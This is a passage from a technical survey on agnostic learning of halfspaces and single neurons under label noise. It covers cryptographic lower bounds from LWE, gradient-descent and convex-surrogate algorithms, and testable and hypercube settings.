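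To show that some halfspace beats guessing, Diakonikolas and colleagues take two parallel halfspaces. One outputs +1 when x·s > 1/3 and the other when x·s < 2/3. Ignoring the noise, both correctly output +1 in the band where x·s is between 1/3 and 2/3. Everywhere else they disagree, so exactly one is right. Their error rates therefore add up to 1 minus the share of points in the band, so at least one errs on less than half the points. With |s| = 10, the band contains about 1.3% of the points, so the better halfspace errs on at most 49.3%. In general, its correlation with the labels is of order 1/|s|.

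### Why the secret must be short

A learner detects the better halfspace only if ε is below roughly 1/|s|. In the standard continuous version of LWE, the secret's length |s| is √d, so a reduction from that version would apply only when ε is below about 1/√d, which is 1% for d = 10,000. To cover larger ε, Diakonikolas and colleagues need LWE to remain hard with a secret of length about 1/ε.

Gupte and coauthors had already reduced ordinary LWE to LWE with secrets that have only r nonzero entries, and reduced that to continuous LWE with a short secret. Their method lengthened the secret by a factor that grew with the number of samples. The 2023 paper removes this factor, leaving a secret of length about √(r·log d). Setting this length equal to 1/ε gives r of about 1/(ε²·log d).

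Shorter secrets are also easier to find. If only r entries are nonzero, trying all the possibilities takes about d^r steps, so the bound on the running time can't have an exponent much above r. The reduction comes close to this limit. Assume that no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(d^β) for any constant β below 1. Then every algorithm that learns halfspaces on Gaussian inputs to error OPT + ε needs time at least

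d^Ω((1/(ε√log d))^α), for every constant α below 2.

The theorem applies when ε is between about 1/√d and 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) for some constant c > 0. For smaller ε, exhaustive search over halfspaces takes less time than this formula gives, and the lower bound becomes 2^(d^0.99).

The theorem rules out polynomial time even at the upper end of its range of ε. When ε is an inverse power of d, the √log d factor hardly matters, and the exponent nearly matches the 1/ε² of L1 regression. When ε = 1/log d, the exponent is only a little below 1/ε. For constant ε, no superpolynomial lower bound is possible, because L1 regression runs in polynomial time. If ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√log d, the reduction gives no bound, and the evidence of hardness comes from the SQ results.

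The same labels also give a lower bound for ReLUs, but a weaker one. A halfspace jumps at its boundary, while a ReLU changes gradually, so the contributions of neighbouring stripes cancel more closely and the correlation is only of order 1/|s|². If a ReLU has correlation ρ with the labels, scaling it by ρ gives squared error at most 1 - ρ², compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The improvement that a learner has to detect is therefore of order 1/|s|⁴. Under the same assumption about LWE, fitting a ReLU to error OPT + ε takes time at least d^Ω((1/(ε·log² d))^α) for every constant α below 1/2. Here ε must be at most 1/(log d)^(2+c), and the lower bound again levels off at 2^(d^0.99). The exponent grows as a power of 1/ε, as in the known algorithms, but the gap between the two powers is larger than for halfspaces.

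### Halfspaces through the origin

The argument with two facing halfspaces needs thresholds, because the two boundaries can't both pass through the origin. It therefore left open whether homogeneous halfspaces might be easier. They are easier in the three-stripe example. Its labels are the same at x and -x, while a homogeneous halfspace gives opposite answers at those two points. Every homogeneous halfspace therefore errs on exactly 50% of inputs, so a learner can match the best one by guessing at random.

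Huang and Juba settled the question in April 2026 in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*. They use the labels from the 2023 reduction, which are +1 just to the right of the origin and -1 just to the left. On both sides, the stripes of labels alternately agree and disagree with the halfspace x·s > 0, starting with one that agrees. The Gaussian density falls with distance from the origin, so each stripe that agrees slightly outweighs the next one out, which disagrees. Huang and Juba add up these differences by writing the stripes as a sum of sine waves, and find that the halfspace's correlation with the labels is of order 1/|s|. With |s| = 10 and no noise, the halfspace errs on about 48% of the points.

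The lower bound for general halfspaces therefore carries over with the same dependence on ε. The 2021 result already covered this case for SQ algorithms, since its proof needs only the sign of v·x. Huang and Juba also extend the hardness to auditing decisions for fairness, where the task is to find which group, among those defined by homogeneous halfspaces, a decision rule treats most unequally.

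LWE still seems hard as of December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but wrote that these do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Several of those standards rely on structured variants of LWE.

### Better algorithms in 2026

Since the exponent 1/ε² is essentially optimal for halfspaces, recent work has looked for algorithms that keep it but improve on L1 regression in other ways. L1 regression is improper, meaning that it outputs a thresholded polynomial instead of a halfspace. The polynomial can have a huge number of coefficients, whereas a halfspace in d dimensions has only d weights and a threshold.

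Diakonikolas and coauthors gave the first proper learner with a comparable running time in 2021. It also starts by fitting a polynomial, then finds the few directions in which the polynomial varies most, searches through the halfspaces that depend only on those directions, and keeps the one that does best on fresh data. Fitting by squared error requires a polynomial of degree 1/ε⁴, and the algorithm takes time d^O(1/ε⁴) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶).

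Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, reduced the running time to d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5). They replace squared error with the logistic loss, which grows only linearly for badly wrong predictions, so a polynomial of degree 1/ε² is enough. They also penalize polynomials that vary in many directions, which keeps the final search small. At ε = 10%, the exponent of d falls from the order of 10,000 to the order of 100. Requiring the output to be a halfspace no longer worsens the dependence on d, although for very small ε the second term makes the proper learner slower than L1 regression.

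Private algorithms can also achieve the optimal exponent. The November 2026 paper *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* gives versions of L1 regression whose output distribution changes only slightly when one training example is replaced. For Gaussian inputs, these versions need no more data than the ordinary algorithm, up to logarithmic factors, unless the privacy requirement is stricter than the accuracy requirement.

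Less is settled for richer classifiers. Pesenti and colleagues showed in March 2026 that L1 regression needs degree only about Γ²/ε², improving on the previous general bound of Γ²/ε⁴. Here Γ measures how much of the Gaussian lies near the classifier's boundary. For classifiers defined by the sign of a polynomial, the new bound nearly matches the 2021 SQ lower bound. For intersections of m halfspaces, the exponent is now at most about log(m)/ε², but the lower bound is only about √log(m)/ε.

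## Efficient algorithms that come within a constant factor of the best fit

On Gaussian and other well-behaved inputs, algorithms can achieve error O(OPT) + ε in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, avoiding the d^O(1/ε²) running time of the additive guarantee, OPT + ε. Awasthi, Balcan and Long gave the first such algorithm for homogeneous halfspaces, on log-concave inputs. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart then gave one for halfspaces with any threshold, on Gaussian inputs, in their work on nasty noise. Both algorithms run in phases, each focusing on points near the current hyperplane. In *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, Diakonikolas and colleagues replaced the phases with ordinary gradient descent on a single loss function, for homogeneous halfspaces on well-behaved inputs.

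### A blurred count of mistakes

Suppose the weight vector w has length 1, so that w·x is the signed distance of x from the hyperplane. The halfspace classifies x correctly when y(w·x) is positive. Counting mistakes means charging 1 when y(w·x) is negative and 0 otherwise, but this function is flat on both sides of the jump and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The 2020 paper smooths the jump with a sigmoid of width σ:

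L(w) = average of S(-y(w·x)), where S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(-t/σ)).

With σ = 0.1, a point at distance 0.3 from the hyperplane has a loss of about 0.05 if it is on the correct side and 0.95 if it is on the wrong side. A point on the hyperplane has a loss of 0.5.

Each step of the algorithm draws one example, moves w a little way down the gradient, and rescales the result to length 1:

v = w + β·S′(w·x)·y·x⊥, and the new w is v/|v|.

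Here β is the step size and x⊥ is the part of x perpendicular to w. The factor S′(w·x), the slope of the sigmoid, is 1/(4σ) on the hyperplane and less than 3% of that at a distance of 5σ, so only examples within a few σ of the hyperplane have much effect.

The examples near w's hyperplane show which way to tilt it. Let w* be the best weight vector and θ its angle with w. If θ is well above σ, then w* assigns +1 to most of the points near one half of w's hyperplane and -1 to most of those near the other half, so nearly all clean labels in this strip pull w towards w*. The strip contains a share of the points proportional to σ, and each point has weight of order 1/σ, so the total pull hardly depends on σ. For Gaussian inputs it is about 1/π, or 0.32.

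If σ is too small, the adversary can corrupt the whole strip. With OPT = 1%, it can flip every label within 0.0125 of a chosen hyperplane, since that strip contains 1% of a Gaussian distribution. With σ = 0.001, the strip includes nearly all the points that affect the gradient, so flipping their labels reverses the pull to -0.32. Flipping half of them would cancel the pull, and gradient descent could stall at a hyperplane far from the best one.

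If σ is too large, the answer is imprecise. Once θ drops below σ, the boundary of w* runs through the strip around w, and the clean labels on either side of that boundary partly cancel. Their net effect on w shrinks roughly in proportion to θ/σ, so a little corruption can stop further progress.

An intermediate width avoids both problems. For Gaussian inputs with OPT = 1% and σ = 0.1, a direct calculation gives a clean pull of about 0.31 at large angles, and the worst possible corruption subtracts about 0.09. Corruption can cancel the pull only once θ has fallen to about 0.05 radians. Gaussian halfspaces at that angle disagree on θ/π = 1.6% of points, so adding the 1% OPT bounds the learner's error at 2.6%.

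Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a general version. If OPT is at most a certain constant times σ, the gradient of L has at least constant length wherever w makes an angle of more than order σ with both w* and -w*. Gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient is small, so it ends within an angle of O(σ) of w* or -w*. If it ends near -w*, flipping the predicted labels gives a good halfspace. On well-behaved inputs, the share of points on which two halfspaces disagree is proportional to the angle between them, so the error is OPT + O(σ). Taking σ proportional to OPT makes the error O(OPT).

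OPT is unknown, so the algorithm runs a binary search over σ and keeps the candidate with the lowest error on fresh data. Each run needs about d/σ⁴ examples. Since σ never has to be smaller than order ε, d/ε⁴ examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and ε = 1%, that is ten billion examples, compared with the million that would suffice with unlimited computing time.

The constants in the proof are also very loose, because they have to cover every well-behaved distribution. On Gaussian inputs, the proof's conditions hold only if OPT is below about five in a billion. The direct calculation above suggests that the true constant for Gaussians is small.

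### Why convex losses fail for halfspaces

Most software for linear classification minimises a convex loss, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines or the logistic loss. Each of these losses is an average of ℓ(-y(w·x)) for some convex, non-decreasing ℓ, so gradient descent can find its minimum. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that minimising such a loss does not guarantee error O(OPT) + ε, whatever the choice of ℓ, even on Gaussian inputs.

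The slope of a convex function never decreases, so a point far on the wrong side of the hyperplane contributes at least as much to the gradient as one just across it, and the contribution also grows with the length of x. The sigmoid flattens out, so distant points have almost no effect.

An adversary can exploit this using only two coordinates. It leaves the labels within distance Z of the origin unchanged and relabels the points beyond Z according to a second halfspace, roughly at right angles to the first. A fraction e^(-Z²/2) of a two-dimensional Gaussian lies beyond Z, so setting Z = √(2 ln(1/OPT)) keeps the corruption within OPT. For OPT = 1%, Z is about 3.

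The distant points exert a total pull of order OPT·Z, while the clean points pull back with at most order θ. At angles much smaller than OPT·√ln(1/OPT), the distant points pull harder, so the minimum of the loss cannot lie there. Every convex loss fails on the same corrupted data set. Heavier tails make this worse because the distant points are then farther away. The table omits all constants, and its heavy-tailed density falls off like |x|^-(2+s) in two dimensions.

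| Inputs | Error of any convex loss, at least of order | OPT = 1% | OPT = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | OPT·√ln(1/OPT) | 2.1% | 0.03% |
| Log-concave | OPT·ln(1/OPT) | 4.6% | 0.09% |
| Heavy-tailed, s = 2.5 | OPT^(1-1/s) | 6.3% | 0.4% |

The figures omit constants, so only the growth within a row is meaningful. As OPT falls from 1% to 0.01%, the ratio of error to OPT rises from 2.1 to 3.0 for Gaussian inputs but from 6.3 to 40 for the heavy-tailed ones. The failure is therefore mild for Gaussian data. The theorem concerns a single convex loss minimised over all the data, so it does not rule out algorithms that solve a series of convex problems on selected points.

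### A convex loss is enough for ReLUs

Fitting a ReLU looks harder, since the squared error of a single neuron can have exponentially many bad local minima. Yet here a convex surrogate does work, as Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression*, proved for neurons with threshold 0 on log-concave inputs. They minimise

average of ½·max(0, w·x)² - y(w·x),

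whose gradient is the average of (max(0, w·x) - y)·x. The gradient of the squared error is the same up to a factor of 2, except that it leaves out every example with w·x < 0. Keeping those examples makes the problem convex.

On Gaussian inputs, the average of max(0, w·x)·x is w/2, so the gradient vanishes when w is twice the average of y·x. Let r be the difference between the label and the output of the best neuron w*, so that r² averages to OPT. Then w - w* is twice the average of r·x, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its length is at most 2√OPT. The outputs of the two neurons therefore differ by at most 2√OPT in root mean square. Since the outputs of w* are √OPT away from the labels, those of w are at most 3√OPT away, and the squared error of w is at most 9·OPT.

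The last step explains the contrast with halfspaces. Corruption can move w by order √OPT, but the squared error grows with the square of that displacement, so it is of order OPT. A halfspace's error grows in proportion to the displacement. For log-concave inputs in general, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the surrogate is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. Strong convexity takes the place of the exact formula w/2 in the argument, and about d/ε² examples suffice.

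The same paper reduces the factor to 1 + η, for any constant η > 0, when the inputs have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Its algorithm first finds a w within order √OPT of w*. Where w·x is clearly positive, the best neuron is almost always linear, so the algorithm fits a linear function by least squares. Where w·x is clearly negative, it predicts 0. In the narrow strip between, it fits a polynomial of degree about 1/η³. The resulting predictor is improper, and the running time is about d^(1/η³), so the exponent is 8 for η = 0.5 and 1,000 for η = 0.1. Daniely earlier gave a scheme of this kind for homogeneous halfspaces, on inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere.

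Ordinary gradient descent on the squared error also works. In *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent*, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2022) showed that, with suitable regularisation, essentially all stationary points of the squared error are nearly optimal on log-concave inputs. For ReLUs, the number of examples falls to about d times a power of log(1/ε). They also gave the first efficient constant-factor learner for the logistic sigmoid, which had been missing even for Gaussian inputs.

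Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023), in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, returned to the convex surrogate with weaker assumptions about the inputs. Strong convexity constrains the loss between every pair of points, whereas sharpness only requires that the gradient at each w have a component of at least μ|w - w*| pointing away from w*, so that a step downhill moves w closer to w*. Corrupted labels change the gradient by at most about √OPT in any direction. The surrogate therefore remains sharp until w is within order √OPT/μ of w*, where w already has error O(OPT).

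To prove sharpness, Wang and colleagues need the inputs on which the best neuron is clearly active to vary in every direction. They also need tails that fall off slightly faster than the inverse fourth power of the distance. Unlike earlier conditions, these allow many heavy-tailed distributions and some discrete ones, but the constant factor is larger and grows like 1/μ². If the active inputs have mean square at least λ in every direction, and "clearly active" means w*·x ≥ γ|w*|, then μ is of order λ²γ. For a Gaussian with γ = 0.5, λ is about 0.3, so 1/μ² is about 500 before further constants. The direct argument gives a factor of 9 in that case.

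### Neurons that are rarely active

These methods break down when the neuron has a large positive threshold. With t = 4, a ReLU with weights of length 1 is active on only about 0.003% of Gaussian inputs. An adversary can write the label 0.00025 wherever w*·x is negative. This adds only 1% as much squared error as ignoring the neuron would, so a learner within a factor of 50 of OPT has to find the neuron. But the false labels contribute about -0.0001 to the average of y(w*·x), while the neuron contributes only 0.00003, so the average of y·x, which worked well at threshold 0, now points the wrong way. The attack works because the squared error from a false label shrinks with the square of the label's size, while its effect on correlations shrinks only in proportion to that size.

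Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals*, proved that this causes every efficient algorithm to fail if it uses the labels only through averages of y·f(x), as many forms of gradient descent do. They also gave an algorithm outside this class that achieves O(OPT) + ε for any threshold. It discards examples whose labels are smaller than about 1/t, which removes the corruptions that add little to the error. It then finds the direction in which the remaining inputs are most spread out and refines it with a reweighted form of gradient descent. Their algorithm still belongs to the SQ class, so general statistical queries are more powerful than correlations with the label even for learning a single ReLU.

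### Other activations and label queries

Zarifis, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation*, extended the constant-factor guarantee to any activation that never decreases and has bounded slope, provided the learner knows the activation and the inputs are Gaussian. Earlier guarantees were not useful for activations with long flat stretches, where the gradient provides no information. The 2025 algorithm adds Gaussian noise to each input and leaves its label unchanged, which smooths the activation so that its flat stretches also provide a useful gradient. It reduces the noise as w approaches w*. The constant does not depend on the dimension or the steepness of the activation.

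Six months later, Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models*, removed the need to know the activation. A single-index model is a function of the form g(w·x), and here the learner must find both g and w. Without g, it can't compute the smoothed gradient. Wang and colleagues instead group the examples by the value of w·x and average y·x⊥ within each group. They tilt w using the direction in which these averages vary most, which requires no estimate of g. The number of examples needed grows as d², and the method works for discontinuous activations, including halfspaces with any threshold.

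A learner also needs more labels when a neuron is rarely active. If the neuron is active on a share p of inputs, a learner that receives random examples needs about d/p labels to see about d active ones. The June 2026 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues can instead ask for the label of any point it chooses. It uses about 1/p queries to find the active region and then about d more nearby. For d = 100 and p = 0.1%, this reduces the number of labels from about 100,000 to about 1,100, ignoring logarithmic factors. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that no learner can do much better.

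Queries reduce the number of labels needed because the learner can choose any input. A learner that can only pick from a pool of random unlabeled inputs still needs about d/p labels, unless the pool is superpolynomially large. Queries are therefore better suited to experiments and simulations, where someone can produce a label for an artificial input, than to archives of existing records.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

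Real inputs are rarely Gaussian, and it can be hard to tell when this matters. We can measure the learned halfspace's error on fresh data, but not OPT, the lowest error any halfspace can achieve. If the measured error is 20%, the labels may be corrupted, or the algorithm may have missed a much better halfspace because the inputs violated its assumptions.

Testable learning, a framework due to Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, addresses this uncertainty. The algorithm first tests the data and may refuse to return a classifier. If it does return one, its error bound must hold whatever the distribution of the inputs, and on truly Gaussian inputs it must nearly always return one. Passing the tests shows only that the inputs resemble a Gaussian in the respects that the proof uses. In *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023), Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues achieved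 O(OPT) + ε in polynomial time for homogeneous halfspaces in this framework. Their algorithm repeatedly focuses on points near the current hyperplane and tests those points. Their 2024 sequel, *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, allows any threshold, with an error bound that doesn't grow with the dimension.

Uniform inputs on the hypercube, where each coordinate is +1 or -1 with equal probability, are further from Gaussian. The hyperplane x₁ + x₂ = 0, for example, passes through half of the points, so an algorithm that relies on thin strips containing few points fails. In *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for this setting whose error tends to zero with OPT and ε. They treat the few largest weights separately and use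 the fact that the sum of many small contributions is close to Gaussian.

The bound from Chandrasekaran and colleagues is of order OPT^(1/25) + ε, which is far weaker than a constant-factor guarantee. At OPT = 1%, OPT^(1/25) is 83%, worse than random guessing, and it falls below 50% only when OPT is under about three in a hundred million. They think the exponent can probably be improved. Their algorithm also tolerates nasty noise, in which the adversary corrupts inputs as well as labels.

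Thresholds have been another obstacle. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues listed as an open question whether an efficient learner could achieve a constant factor for general halfspaces or ReLUs on any class of structured inputs broader than Gaussians. They see halfspaces as a significant bottleneck. For example, the algorithm of Zarifis and colleagues for other activations learns a halfspace first to find its starting point.
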